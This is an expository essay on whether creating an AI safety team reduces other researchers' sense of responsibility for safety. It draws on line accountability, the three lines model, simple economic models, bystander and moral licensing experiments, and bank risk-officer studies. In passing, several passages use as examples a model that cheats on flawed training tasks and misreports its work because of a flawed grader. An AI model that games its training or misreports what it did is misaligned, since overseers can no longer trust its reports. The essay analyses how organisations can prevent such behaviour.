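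NASA eventually took the cautious option, bringing the capsule back empty and the astronauts home on another spacecraft. But it had approved the flight without resolving thruster problems it knew about from earlier tests. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said the agency's hands-off approach to the contract had left it knowing too little about the capsule's systems to certify it with confidence, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026). NASA had the power to refuse the flight but lacked the knowledge to use that power well.

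## The case that the effect depends on who stays accountable

The third position is that researchers' sense of responsibility for safety depends on who has to answer when a model misbehaves. A company could give its safety team money, access and a veto and still have researchers who think safety is somebody else's problem. But on this view, if the people who run the training still answer for its risks, a specialist team does not reduce their ownership of safety.

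This position rests on line accountability, the rule that whoever runs an activity answers for its risks, whatever specialists advise. *Why AI safety has to live wherever AI is deployed*, a 2026 essay by a cybersecurity practitioner, credits the Cloud Security Alliance with a short version of the rule, which is that a company can hand over the work of managing a risk but still has to answer for it. Buffett followed the same rule at Berkshire.

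Under line accountability, the researcher whose training task lets the model look up the answer can still ask the safety team for help, and the team may still catch flaws that she misses. But the head of the training run knows that if the model cheats next year, he will have to explain why, and he can't excuse it by saying the safety team never warned him. So he has a reason to ask her, before training starts, whether she has read the model's attempts.

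After talking to practitioners, FMSB (2026), a standards body for financial markets, similarly concluded that companies manage risks such as misconduct and technology failures better when the decision-makers closest to a risk own it and expert staff oversee and challenge them. This conclusion reflects practitioners' informed opinion about what works.

### The three lines model

Many large companies formalize line accountability in the three lines model. The first line is the people who run an activity, take its risks and have to manage them. The second line is specialists who help the first line, monitor it and challenge its decisions. The third line is internal auditors, who check the work of both groups and report to the board.

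The Institute of Internal Auditors publishes the best-known version of the three lines model. Under its 2020 text, a company may blend the first two lines or separate them, and one person may have duties in both. But responsibility for managing risk "remains a part of first line roles." Banks often must let their chief risk officer report directly to the board, and even then the people running the business stay responsible for its risks.

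The IIA says that all the roles operate at the same time, and rejects the reading of "line" as a row of defenders, each waiting for whatever gets past the one in front. If the researcher thinks of the safety team as the next defender, she can leave the flawed task for them to deal with. She can't do that if she and the team are both supposed to be working on the task while she builds it.

The IIA replaced this text in July 2026, according to its *Statements of Position*. The new version keeps the same basic structure and covers accountability and overlapping duties in more detail (Mims, 2026, *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*).

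### A named job for each line

In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Schuett (2022) suggests that at an AI research lab, the lead of each research project would be responsible for that project's risks. Managers of whole areas, such as reinforcement learning, would sit above the project leads, and a single executive, such as the chief scientific officer, would be at the top. Schuett advises against splitting the top job between several executives, because that can dilute responsibility.

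A chief risk officer would head the second line, which would include risk managers, lawyers and compliance staff. They would draft policies, train researchers and question whether the first line's precautions work. The head of internal audit would lead the third line. An auditor could, for example, pick fifty finished training tasks at random and check whether anyone had read the model's attempts at them and what happened to any flaws the specialists reported.

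It's less obvious where a safety team belongs. Schuett thought AI companies should generally avoid giving second-line duties to their technical safety and ethics teams, because these teams rarely saw themselves as responsible for managing risk. He also warned that a big technology company that already had a risk team could diffuse responsibility by adding another just for AI. Schuett favors specialists, so this warning is a notable concession to Musk's side. He was less worried about smaller labs, which usually had no risk team to duplicate.

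Many safety teams already do second-line work, because they test models for dangerous abilities and advise on whether to release them. Schuett's test for company lawyers would help determine which line a safety researcher belongs to. Lawyers are in the first line if they are responsible for making the company comply with the law, and in the second if they only give advice. By the same test, safety researchers who run a stage of training, such as one that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, are in the first line for that stage. They should be accountable for the result, and someone else should check it.

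The European Union has since written a similar division into its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Companies can follow the Code or show in other ways that they comply with EU law (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Under the Code's safety chapter (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu), executives who run risky activities, such as the head of research, own the large-scale risks their models create. They pass parts of that responsibility down to the managers of particular research areas. A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them. Except at small companies, this person must not also run research or product development. A third person, such as the head of internal audit, assures the board that the precautions are adequate.

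Under the Code, an executive who ran both research and safety, as Jimmy Ba did at xAI, could own these risks but could not also monitor them. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines similarly give ownership to the senior leader of each training run. The Code also has the company's board oversee whether everyone with a risk role gets enough staff, money, information and computing power, which would address part of the Columbia board's concern about funding.

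### How a team's work changes a researcher's effort

Whether a safety team reduces other researchers' effort on safety should depend on what the team does. A small model with invented numbers illustrates why.

Let e be the hours a week that a researcher spends on the safety of her tasks, and let T be the hours that the safety team spends on them. Suppose that an hour of the team's work can replace an hour of hers. Economists call two such things substitutes. She chooses e to maximize

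b·ln(T + e) − c·e.

The first part is the value she places on safety work, whoever does it, and b is larger the more she cares. The logarithm, ln, makes each extra hour worth a little less than the one before. The second part is the cost of her own time, at c per hour. She stops working when one more hour is worth exactly what it costs her, which happens when b/(T + e) = c, so

e = b/c − T.

With b = 10 and c = 1, she does 10 hours of safety work when there is no team. If the company pays a team to do 4 hours, she cuts back to 6, and the total stays at 10. The total rises only if the team does more than 10 hours, by which point she has stopped doing any.

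Now suppose that she is accountable for safety, so that each hour she spends on it also earns her a small reward, a, perhaps through her performance review. She now maximizes

b·ln(T + e) + a·e − c·e,

and her best choice becomes

e = b/(c − a) − T.

If a = 0.2 and the team still does 4 hours, she works 8.5 hours instead of 6, and the total rises to 12.5.

However, she still relies on the team when she is accountable. With the same reward and no team, she would have worked 12.5 hours, so she works one hour less for every hour the team adds. The reward only raises the number of hours she cuts back from. For her to work 10 hours again with the team in place, a would have to be about 0.29. So for this kind of work, keeping researchers accountable does not by itself prevent a team from doing harm. A company can make up for the harm, but only if it holds researchers to account firmly enough.

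The result is quite different if the team's work makes hers more productive. The two are then complements, and she might maximize

B·√((1 + T)·e) − c·e,

where B measures how much she values the result. The team's hours now multiply the effect of hers instead of adding to them. Her best choice is

e = (B/2c)² × (1 + T).

If B/c = 4 and no one holds her accountable, she works 4 hours a week with no team and 8 hours when T = 1. With c = 1 and the same reward of a = 0.2, accountability adds 2.25 hours a week if there is no team and 4.5 hours if T = 1.

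Fixing other researchers' models afterwards is the safety team activity that most clearly substitutes for those researchers' own safety work. If safety researchers retrain a finished model so that it stops misreporting its work, the researcher whose grader caused the misreporting can leave the grader unchanged. A monitor that blocks bad behavior after release has much the same effect.

Building tools for other researchers is more likely to complement their own safety work. Suppose the safety team writes a program that picks out the twenty most suspicious attempts from a thousand. Previously, a researcher didn't bother reading attempts because she could spend an hour on it and find nothing. With the program, she will probably find something in that hour. A short course on how models cheat might help in the same way.

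Some of a safety team's activities can either replace a researcher's work or leave it with her. If the team finds a flaw in her task and fixes it without telling her, it has done her work for her. If it sends the task back with an explanation, she has to fix the flaw herself, and she may recognize a similar one next time.

Useful tools won't always lead people to work longer, though. If ten minutes with the new program is enough to find everything worth finding, she may well stop there. Her hours would fall while her tasks became safer, and a company that measured ownership by hours would wrongly conclude that her ownership had fallen.

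### When the lines blur

The main objection to the three lines model is that it can produce the diffusion of responsibility it should prevent. Schuett quotes a version of this objection from the academic literature: "when there are several people in charge—no one really is." For example, a researcher may rely on the specialists to review a doubtful grader, the specialists may rely on her because she built it, and the auditors may see two signatures and check no further.

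People who work under the model describe something similar. In interviews for a 2020 article in Enterprise Risk, a magazine for risk managers, some people said that members of the first line didn't think of themselves as the first line and just got on with their jobs. Several interviewees called interpretations of the model fluid and messy, and the two lines did not know the same things. Zhivitskaya (2015), in *The practice of Risk Oversight since the Global Financial Crisis*, drew on 61 interviews and 17 weeks inside large financial firms in London, and found that practitioners interpreted the model differently, which blurred the boundaries between the lines.

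Blurred accountability can also waste effort. FMSB's *3 Lines Model and Risk Register* (2023) reported that the three lines model had contributed to difficulties including disputed accountabilities, knowledge stuck in separate departments and too much duplication. *The three lines of defence* (Holden, 2021) quotes a warning that, in the worst cases, risk groups do little except argue about whose job something is.

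The UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, which investigated bank failures and scandals, wrote in *Changing banking for good* (2013) that the three lines of defence appeared to have promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security." It found that accountability had been diluted and that risk staff lacked the status to challenge the people making money. Senior bankers who could not plead ignorance said that everyone had taken part in a decision, so no individual was to blame. The commission called this the "Murder on the Orient Express defence," after the Agatha Christie novel in which the suspects share the guilt.

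Defenders reply that these failures come from applying the model badly. Schuett takes the criticisms seriously but doesn't think they discredit the model as a whole. The Bank of England, responding to the commission, said that large organizations have to delegate tasks but must not let this dilute the responsibility of their most senior people. It quoted the commission's principle that "responsibility that is too thinly diffused can be too readily disowned." On this view, the way to fix unclear responsibility is to name one owner for each risk and keep that person responsible however many specialists help.

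Naming someone as accountable won't achieve much by itself. The commission found that senior bankers knew they would not be punished for what they could not see, and so had a reason not to look. The head of a training run who never asks about graders could plead ignorance in the same way, so he has to answer for what reasonable checks would have shown him as well as what he knew.

If defenders also blame every failure on poor implementation, no failure can count against the model. Schuett found no good studies of whether the three lines reduce risk, and the evidence he did find was only about internal audit. He cites a survey of 37 multinational companies in Germany, in which managers of audited business units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones. The survey is small, relies on impressions, and concerns auditors, who matter least to whether specialists weaken the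 first line.

The model's popularity is also weak evidence. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, also cited by Schuett, 75% of those who knew the model said their organization followed it. But according to Marks, in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*, IIA leaders said the 2013 original was meant to explain how internal audit relates to other groups and was never a framework for companies to adopt. Marks, a longtime critic of the model, argues that the 2026 definition of the second line is so broad that it could include finance staff and production supervisors, and he can't think of any board decision it would change.

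The third position can withstand most of this criticism because it depends only on a narrower claim, not on all three lines. The claim is that a named owner who faces consequences and has the information to act will keep up safety effort when specialists arrive. This could turn out to be false, since a company could meet all of those conditions and still find its researchers doing less safety work.

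An AI company would also have to check that the accountability was real. *Navigating Institutional Complexity* (Palermo, Power and Ashby, 2016) followed British financial firms' efforts to reform their attitudes to risk for four years, and found that these efforts tended to drift toward standardized measures that an auditor could check. An AI company might likewise end up counting how many researchers had signed a form confirming they had reviewed their graders, which is much easier than finding out whether they had reviewed them well.

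### Where the three positions part

Much of the dispute comes down to four questions, and evidence could help with each of them.

One disagreement is over whether having a safety specialist lowers other people's effort. The argument from Musk's side depends on a large drop. Defenders of a separate team can accept some loss, because they think capability researchers were doing little safety work to begin with. Supporters of line accountability expect the effect to vary, with larger losses where the team cleans up after others and smaller losses, or even gains, where it gives other researchers better tools. If effort fell just as much under every arrangement, that would seriously weaken their position.

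A specialist might also encourage people to take bigger risks, even if they work as hard as before. A researcher could check every task as carefully as she used to, but start training on tasks she would once have thrown out, because she trusts the safety team to deal with the consequences. Organizational licensing is the claim that appointing a risk specialist leads other staff to police their own risk-taking less. The equations above leave this out, since the researcher in them chooses only how many hours to work. To limit such risks, defenders of a separate team would rely on its right to stop a training run, while supporters of line accountability would rely on the head of the run having too much to lose.

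The positions also differ on whether integration reduces independence. Musk would have no separate department, whereas the Columbia board wanted technical authority and money kept out of the program manager's hands. The IIA takes a position between them. In its 2020 text, second-line specialists are "never fully independent" of management, because their advice is part of how managers make decisions, and only auditors are fully independent. This could be a problem for the third position, because safety researchers who build good tools probably have to sit with the people who use them, which raises the board's worry about inspectors becoming too familiar with the work. A company could put the tool-builders inside the research groups and keep the people who judge the finished model outside, though the judges would then know less about the model.

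Finally, line accountability depends more than the other two positions do on whether anyone can trace alignment results to individuals. In the first set of equations, accountability works through a, the reward for each hour of safety work, and a manager who can't tell good safety work from bad has no basis for giving that reward. If a falls to zero, the researcher goes back to working 6 hours. The same difficulty in measuring work led Holmstrom and Milgrom to separate jobs that are easy to measure from jobs that are not. A model's tendency to misreport its work may come from one grader, from hundreds of them, or from the text used in pretraining, and the people responsible may have moved to another company by the time anyone notices.

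The behavior is easier to trace to a training run than to a person, which is one reason to hold the head of the run responsible for the whole result. The head would still have to decide which researchers had been careful, and could judge them on visible things, such as whether they read the model's attempts and how quickly they fixed flaws that others reported. These signs would not be fully reliable, because a researcher who did all of that could still build a task that taught the model to cheat, and one who did none of it might avoid doing so by luck.

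## What experiments on shared and delegated responsibility show

The crowding-out equations assumed that a researcher does less safety work when a safety team is also doing some. Since the 1960s psychologists have tested whether people behave this way, often by staging emergencies in front of students. In diffusion of responsibility, a researcher leaves a flawed task alone because someone else may deal with it. Psychologists have also studied moral licensing, in which people feel freer to do something questionable after they or their group have done something good. The researcher then leaves the task alone because she feels that she or her company has already done enough good.

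### The seizure experiment

In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) had New York University students discuss the personal problems of college life over an intercom, each from a separate room. One speaker mentioned that he was prone to seizures. When his turn came again, he began to stammer and choke, asked for help, and said he was going to die. His voice and all the others the student heard were recordings. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student could hear the seizure but could not tell what the other listeners were doing. Darley and Latané varied how many others the student thought were listening, and timed how long the student took to leave the room and report the emergency.

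| People who could hear the seizure, as the student believed | Share of students who reported it before it ended | Average time to report | Chance that at least one person in such a group would report it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (only her) | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| 2 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| 5 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The last column applies a formula from the same paper. If each of n listeners reports with probability P, and none of them knows what the others are doing, the chance that at least one reports is

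1 − (1 − P)ⁿ.

With five listeners, the chance that at least one helps is 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84%. Although each person was far less likely to act, the victim's chance of getting help by the end of the seizure hardly changed. Similarly, in the crowding-out equations, the researcher cut her hours by as much as the team added, so the total stayed at 10.

Having more listeners did delay help, however. After 45 seconds, the chance that anyone had reported the seizure was about 50% with one listener and zero with five. Delay would also matter with a flawed training task, because the model may train on it while everyone waits for someone else to speak up.

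Many of the students who stayed in their rooms had trembling hands and sweating palms, and they often asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right. So students made less effort to help without obviously caring less. Darley and Latané thought that those who stayed were still deciding whether to act when the experiment ended. They concluded that the presence of others made people feel less responsible, but their evidence for this was weak. When they gave the students a list of 15 thoughts and asked which had crossed their minds, the answers did not differ significantly between conditions.

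Students in the larger groups also said they had known others were listening but that this had not affected what they did, though the table shows that it had. If an AI company asked its researchers whether the safety team had made them less careful, they might well say no and be just as sincere and mistaken.

### How widely the effect holds

The main comparison in the seizure experiment involved only 52 students, but many other experiments had similar results. In a 1981 review by Latané and Nida, people helped more often when alone than in groups in 48 of 56 comparisons. *Bystander Effect*, by Barleben and O'Mahony, reports that about 75% of people who were alone helped, compared with less than 53% of people in groups.

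*The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 people. On average, the presence of others lowered helping by about a third of a standard deviation (g = −0.35). At that effect size, a randomly chosen person who was alone would be more helpful than a randomly chosen person in company about 60% of the time. The effect is modest, and much smaller than the drop from 85% to 31% in the original experiment.

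The effect also varies a lot around the average. Fischer and colleagues found that it was weaker in dangerous situations, probably because people recognize a dangerous emergency faster and more clearly. In an earlier experiment by Fischer and others, reported by The Psychologist, participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When he was small and skinny, 50% of those sitting alone went to help her, but 6% of those sitting with someone else did. When he was large and brutish, the figures were 44% and 40%.

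A flawed training task is much more like the case of the skinny man. Nothing signals an emergency, and the model's score goes up. The researcher may not even be sure there is a problem, since an attempt that copies the human fix also passes the tests. Many of the students who heard the seizure had similar doubts. Of the 65 who filled in the list of thoughts, 26 said they hadn't known exactly what was happening and 20 said they had thought it must be a fake. So diffusion of responsibility is probably strongest for the flaws that a safety team most needs other researchers to report.

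Evidence from street cameras is more encouraging. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied 219 recordings of public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, England. In 90.9% of them, at least one bystander stepped in to calm things down or help a victim. Each additional bystander raised the odds of someone stepping in by about 10%.

This is compatible with the laboratory results, because Philpot and colleagues measured whether *anyone* helped. On average, about 16 bystanders were present and fewer than four intervened. A victim can be likely to get help even when most bystanders do nothing. For example, if 16 people each had only a 14% chance of acting, independently of one another, at least one would act 91% of the time.

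There are also reasons not to apply the 90.9% figure to a research department. People in the street could see the conflict and each other, and a calming gesture was enough to count as intervening. Philpot and colleagues also excluded conflicts where police or paramedics were present from the start. Their recordings therefore show how ordinary people act before specialists arrive, a situation closer to that of a company with no safety team. Passers-by might well not have intervened if they had seen police already at the scene.

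### A game in which one helper is enough

Emergencies frighten and confuse people, so it is hard to tell whether those who hold back are panicking or reasoning that someone else will act. A recent experiment by Oguni, Tham and Ishii removed most of the fear. Dolan (2026) reports in *Gratitude makes people more helpful, but it doesn’t overcome the bystander effect* that the researchers gave 867 people in Japan ten points each, worth real money, and asked whether they would give five to someone who had none. Only one gift was needed, and any others would be wasted. People chose privately in three situations, as the only potential helper, as one of three and as one of five. They gave less often when there were more potential helpers.

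Before playing, some participants spent five minutes writing about a time when they had felt thankful for someone's help. They gave more often than participants who wrote about their morning routine, but as group size increased, giving fell by almost the same amount in both conditions. Hiring people who care about safety may therefore raise the amount of care without stopping them from relying on the safety team, as in the crowding-out equations.

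An extension of the earlier rule about when a fix is worthwhile shows how this kind of reasoning can leave everyone worse off. As before, the fix costs C = $500 and an uncaught flaw costs H = $5,000, but now n researchers have all noticed the flaw, care equally about the company's losses, and can't talk to each other. If everyone were certain to fix it, each would prefer to leave it to the rest. If nobody would, each would prefer to act. The stable outcome is that each acts with some probability p, just high enough that acting and waiting cost the same:

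(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ × H = C.

The chance that nobody acts is then

(C/H)^(n/(n−1)).

In an example of what economists call the volunteer's dilemma, a researcher working alone always fixes a flaw. With two researchers, each fixes it 90% of the time, and it survives 1% of the time. With five, each fixes it 44% of the time, and it survives 5.6% of the time. With ten, it survives 7.7% of the time.

The company can avoid the dilemma by giving the job to one named person. He always fixes the flaw because he knows nobody else will, and the other nine do nothing. Their ownership of safety, measured by effort, falls to zero, but the outcome is as good as it can be. This is a strong argument for a safety team, but it holds only if the person with the job notices the flaw as readily as the others would have, and the researcher who built the task usually notices it first.

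Real colleagues can talk, so one of them could quickly solve the problem by writing "I'm fixing this one." A shared list of known flaws with a name beside each would solve it more reliably.

### When the other bystander is an expert

A safety team adds expertise as well as people, and two of the seizure experiments tested the effect of expertise. Darley and Latané led some students to believe that the only other listener was a premedical student who sometimes worked in the emergency wards of Bellevue Hospital. All five students in this condition reported the seizure in time, compared with 62% when the other listener had no medical experience.

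Darley and Latané concluded that the listener's medical experience made no detectable difference, but with only five people they could hardly have detected one. If the true reporting rate had been 62%, all five would still have reported the seizure about 9% of the time by chance. The result doesn't support the idea that experts make others passive, but the sample is too small to provide much evidence against it.

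Schwartz and Clausen (1970), in *Responsibility, norms, and helping in an emergency*, repeated the seizure experiment with 179 students and looked more closely at bystanders' medical expertise. Women helped more slowly when others were present, and more slowly still when one of them was medically competent. Men did not slow down significantly in the presence of others. With a competent bystander present, students were also more likely to report the emergency and less likely to help the victim directly.

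This is the closest parallel to a safety team in the bystander experiments. The change in the kind of help suggests that the researcher with the flawed task would send it to the safety team more often and repair it herself less often.

Whether the change does harm depends on who is better placed to act. A person with medical training is probably better placed to help someone having a seizure, but the researcher who wrote a flawed grader usually knows it better than a specialist does.

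Schwartz and Clausen also found that students helped faster and more directly when they had information about what to do, or when they tended to see themselves as responsible. Women who readily accepted reasons for denying responsibility slowed down most when other people were present. A safety team that teaches researchers how to fix a grader might therefore undo some of the passivity that its expertise encourages.

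This evidence comes from students who had never met, in one emergency lasting a few minutes, and the slowing appeared in only one sex. Schwartz and Clausen divided their 179 students among many combinations of conditions, so each group was small. The experiment is a good reason to suspect that a specialist makes other people less likely to act directly, but it can't show how large the effect would be among researchers who have worked beside the same specialist for years.

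### Leaders and people asked to keep watch

People given a role behave quite differently from people who merely happen to be present. *Who's in Charge Here?* (Baumeister, Chesner and colleagues, 1988) describes an experiment in which students were working on a group task when one member had what sounded like a choking fit. Students assigned to be subordinates generally did not help, but those assigned to be group leaders were quite likely to, even though helping meant breaking the experiment's rules and giving up the leader's role.

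The leaders' job had nothing to do with medical emergencies. Baumeister and colleagues concluded that leading a group makes people feel responsible for whatever happens in it. This supports line accountability, since it suggests that the head of a training run might take on responsibility for a safety problem outside their job description. It also suggests giving responsibility to that person before giving it to an adviser with no authority over the run.

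But most researchers at an AI company are more like the subordinates. A strong leader may take responsibility while everyone below leaves the matter to the leader. Comparing leaders with subordinates also doesn't show whether the subordinates would have helped more in a group with no leader. They may have behaved as they would in any group of bystanders.

Even a role much smaller than leadership can have a large effect. For *Crime, Commitment, and the Responsive Bystander* (Moriarty, 1975), researchers staged thefts on Jones Beach, near New York City, in the summer of 1972. One team member left a portable radio on a blanket, and another stole it. About one in five people nearby tried to stop the thief when the owner had said nothing to them. According to ABC News' *Re-Creating the 'Beach Blanket Experiment'* (2009), 95% did when the owner had asked them to keep an eye on the radio. Moriarty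 got a similar result with a suitcase in New York cafeterias. A pretest for *Sex Differences in Bystander Intervention in a Theft* (Austin, 1979) found that nobody could be counted on to step in unless they had agreed to beforehand.

People who had agreed to watch the radio were also more likely to notice the theft, so asking someone to watch apparently improves attention as well as willingness to act. A loss of attention is harder to correct than a loss of willingness, because a researcher who never notices that a model has cheated has nothing to fix or report.

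For defenders of a safety team, the beach experiment shows why somebody should have the job. The safety researcher is like the neighbor who agreed to watch the radio, and the capability researchers are like the other sunbathers, who mostly let the thief go. But Moriarty's results support the third position just as well, because he compared people who had been asked with people who had not, and an AI company can ask anyone. A manager could say to each researcher, "Please read fifty of the model's attempts at your own tasks before we train on them." If the effect carried over, the researchers would notice more cheating whether or not the company had a safety team.

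Moriarty did not test how the person on the next blanket behaves after hearing someone else agree to watch, which would be the closest parallel to a researcher who knows that the safety team is on duty. He also tested only a single request, in which one person asked another to watch one radio for a few minutes. A researcher who gets a similar request every month for two years may stop taking it seriously.

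### Strangers and colleagues

Nearly all of the early bystander experiments used strangers, which makes them a poor match for a research group. Fischer and colleagues found that the effect was weaker when the bystanders were not strangers, and in one experiment it reversed.

In *Group Cohesiveness, Social Norms, and Bystander Intervention*, Rutkowski, Gruder and Romer (1983) brought 144 male students to the laboratory in groups of six. Half of the groups spent 20 minutes talking about college and family life and looking for things they had in common. The others only listened to a recording of such a conversation. The experimenters then split them into groups of two or four and put each student in a separate room, where he heard a maintenance worker fall and scream that he couldn't move his ankle.

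Among students who had not talked, 55% helped in groups of two and 26% in groups of four. Among those who had talked, 47% helped in groups of two and 69% in groups of four. Darley and Latané's formula uses these rates to calculate the worker's chance of getting help from at least one person. Going from groups of two to groups of four, that chance fell from about 80% to 70% when the students had not talked and rose from about 72% to 99% when they had.

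The students' answers afterwards fit poorly with the idea that people hold back because they expect someone else to act. Those who had talked expected more strongly that someone else would respond, which should have made them less willing to help. Yet in groups of four, they helped far more often than the students who had not talked. Rutkowski and colleagues suggested that people in a friendly group follow its norms more closely, including the norm of helping people in need. The students had little reason to worry about facing each other later, because they did not expect to meet again.

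Rutkowski and colleagues cite a 1980 experiment by Gottlieb and Carver in which group size made no significant difference when people expected to meet again. A researcher who left a flaw for her colleagues to find would have to face them when they found it, so diffusion of responsibility may be weaker in a research group than in most of the experiments.

This is good news only if the group's norm is to take care. Rutkowski and colleagues mention an older study in which close-knit groups produced more than others when the norm was to work hard, and less when the norm was to take it easy. In a team that admires fast releases, closeness might make members less likely to report anything that would delay a release.

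Capability researchers may be friends with each other but hardly know the safety team, which could limit the benefit of friendship. In experiments by Levine and Crowther that Barleben and O'Mahony describe, people watched footage of a man attacking a woman. Women said they would be more likely to intervene when surrounded by other women, but less likely when they were with men. If the same is true of departments, the presence of a separate safety team could make other researchers less likely to act, and embedding safety specialists in research groups might help. This evidence is indirect, though, because men and women watching an assault differ in more ways than two research departments do.

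### Moral licensing

A researcher might spend her morning helping the safety team write a test for dangerous abilities, then spend the afternoon training a model on tasks she knows are doubtful. She does so because she feels she has already done good that day, not because she expects someone else to catch the problem. Experimenters study this by having some people do something good and then comparing their later behavior with a control group's.

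*A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) combined 91 studies with 7,397 participants. The average effect was d = 0.31, similar to the bystander effect's 0.35. On this evidence alone, the two mechanisms would look about equally well supported.

But the average study had only about 81 participants. A simple comparison of two groups needs about 330 to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.31. Most studies with 81 participants would miss a real effect of that size, and those that found one would tend to overestimate it. If journals published mostly the studies that found an effect, the average would be too high. Blanken and colleagues found larger effects in published studies than in unpublished ones, and warned that researchers would need many more participants to draw solid conclusions.

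The same worry led to a reanalysis, *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?* (Kuper and Bott, 2019). Earlier meta-analyses had put the effect above 0.30, but Kuper and Bott pointed out that several large replications had found either no effect or a much smaller one. Large replications deserve more trust than many small studies because chance affects them less and researchers tend to publish them whatever the results.

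More recently, Ferguson (2024) analyzed 217 effects from 31,242 people to try to explain when licensing occurs. A good deed reliably led to licensing only in studies that measured whether people then did something bad, not in those that measured whether they skipped an optional good deed. For a capability researcher, this would make licensing a better explanation of taking a risk, such as training on a task she knows to be broken, than of failing to volunteer for extra checks. Organizational licensing, which researchers have looked for in banks, is also a claim about risk-taking.

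*Observation moderates the moral licensing effect* (2025), a meta-analysis of 115 experiments with 21,770 participants, found a licensing effect of 0.65 when other people observed the participants and 0.13 when nobody did. Correcting for publication bias reduced these to 0.51 and −0.01. In the observed experiments, the data were about nine times more likely if licensing existed than if it didn't, while in the unobserved experiments they were about nine times more likely if it didn't exist. The difference would explain why many online studies, in which people sit alone at a computer, failed to find the effect.

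On this account, licensing is mostly about reputation, because people who have shown others that they are good can do something doubtful without looking bad. That makes the effect harder to dismiss at an AI company, where colleagues see much of what a researcher does. The corrected figure of 0.51 is larger than the average bystander effect. But the comparison between watched and unwatched people is across different experiments, which may have differed in many other ways. An experiment that randomly assigned people to be watched or left alone would give better evidence.

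### Whose good deed is it?

These experiments usually test whether people behave worse after their own good deed. When a company creates a safety team, a capability researcher hasn't done a good deed herself. Licensing would affect her only if she treated the company's good deed as partly hers and felt that it excused what she did next. Some employees are proud enough of their company's safety work to do this, but the meta-analyses cover people's own good deeds, so they can't show that licensing also works this way.

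Licensing fits executives better, because they decide to fund the safety team and announce it while outsiders watch. If licensing works through reputation, a chief executive who has just announced a large safety budget might feel freer to approve a hurried release. This would be a subtler version of Musk's complaint about departments that exist to reassure outsiders. It could happen even if other researchers worked as carefully as before.

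The theory also makes conflicting predictions about people who work together for years. In *Moral Licensing*, Donnelly (2024) writes that a good deed tends to lead people to behave worse afterwards if it was recent or required no sacrifice, but to go on behaving well if it was long ago or required sacrifice. The effect also depends on whether people see the deed as progress towards a goal or as a sign of commitment to a value.

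If a company founded its safety team four years ago, the founding is in the distant past, which should make a capability researcher more careful. The founding also required no sacrifice from her, which should make her less careful. If she sees the team as proof that her company is committed to safety, that should make her more careful. With so many conditions, the theory could be made to fit almost any behavior afterward. Donnelly says it is not well understood when each outcome occurs.

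### Which mechanism has the firmer support

The evidence for diffusion of responsibility is stronger than the evidence for licensing. Experiments spanning more than half a century have found it in staged seizures, accidents and assaults, and in a game about points. Some of the older experiments were as small as the licensing studies, and publication bias may have inflated their average effect too. But the 2026 gratitude experiment was a registered report, meaning a journal agreed to publish it before anyone knew the results. It had 867 participants and found that people helped less as the number of potential helpers grew. Licensing did badly in several large replications, and its defenders now say the effect depends on who is watching.

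Applying diffusion to a safety team also requires fewer assumptions. The capability researcher only has to believe that someone else may deal with the flaw, and a safety team gives her good reason to believe that. She doesn't have to take credit for the team's work or think about her own goodness.

The firm evidence is for the broad claim that people do less when others could act. The narrower claim that *specialists* make other people do less rests mainly on results from the women students in Schwartz and Clausen's experiment. The effect on long-standing colleagues could be small, or could even go the other way, as results from students who had talked for only 20 minutes suggest. Most of these experiments measured what people did and gave much weaker evidence about what they felt. Rutkowski and colleagues did ask students how responsible they had felt, and found no significant difference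 between groups of two and groups of four, even though the students' behavior differed a great deal.

The two mechanisms would have different effects if the safety team were away for two weeks. If capability researchers have been relying on the team to catch their mistakes, they should read more of the model's attempts while it is away, because nobody else is checking them. If working for a company that cares about safety makes them feel they have already done their part, their behavior should hardly change, because the company still has its safety team and everyone knows the team is coming back.

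## Evidence from banks on risk officers, compliance staff and personal accountability

The idea of organizational licensing comes from research on banks. In 2000, fewer than 1% of 157 large US banks had a chief risk officer, an executive who oversees risk across the whole bank. By 2008, nearly 27% did. Banks have to report much of what they hold, so researchers could check whether those with a chief risk officer took more or less risk.

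### Risk officers and risky derivatives

*The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017), by Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin, examines these banks' derivatives between 1995 and 2010. Derivatives are the contracts whose risks Buffett refused to delegate. They are usually measured by their notional amount, which is the value of whatever the contracts refer to. If two banks agree to swap the interest payments on a $100 million loan, the notional amount is $100 million, though each bank may stand to lose only a few million. The notional amount shows how much derivatives business a bank does, but gives only a rough idea of what it could lose.

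Banks with a chief risk officer were substantially more likely to make heavy use of the riskiest kinds of derivatives, according to the University of Toronto, where Pernell worked. These were swaps, credit derivatives (which pay out if a borrower defaults) and options arranged privately instead of traded on an exchange. The other party to such a contract may fail to pay, and the bank may be unable to exit it at a fair price. Banks with a risk officer did not hold more futures and forwards, which are older and safer. This makes faster growth a less likely explanation for the difference, because a growing bank would probably hold more of every kind.

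Pernell and colleagues offered two explanations. One is that the risk officers had their own agenda. Risk managers had gained influence during the financial troubles of the 1980s and lost it in the boom of the 1990s, when nobody was worried about catastrophe. To show that they were still useful, they began to promise higher profits for a given amount of risk. On this view, a bank that stayed well below its risk limit was wasting room to take more risk. According to Newswise, risk officers saw derivatives as a way to raise a bank's risk to its limit.

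The other explanation is organizational licensing. Once a senior executive was in charge of risk, trading desk managers may have concluded that someone else was dealing with it and stopped policing themselves. Pernell and colleagues based this explanation on the moral licensing experiments, though assuming that someone else is handling risk sounds more like diffusion of responsibility.

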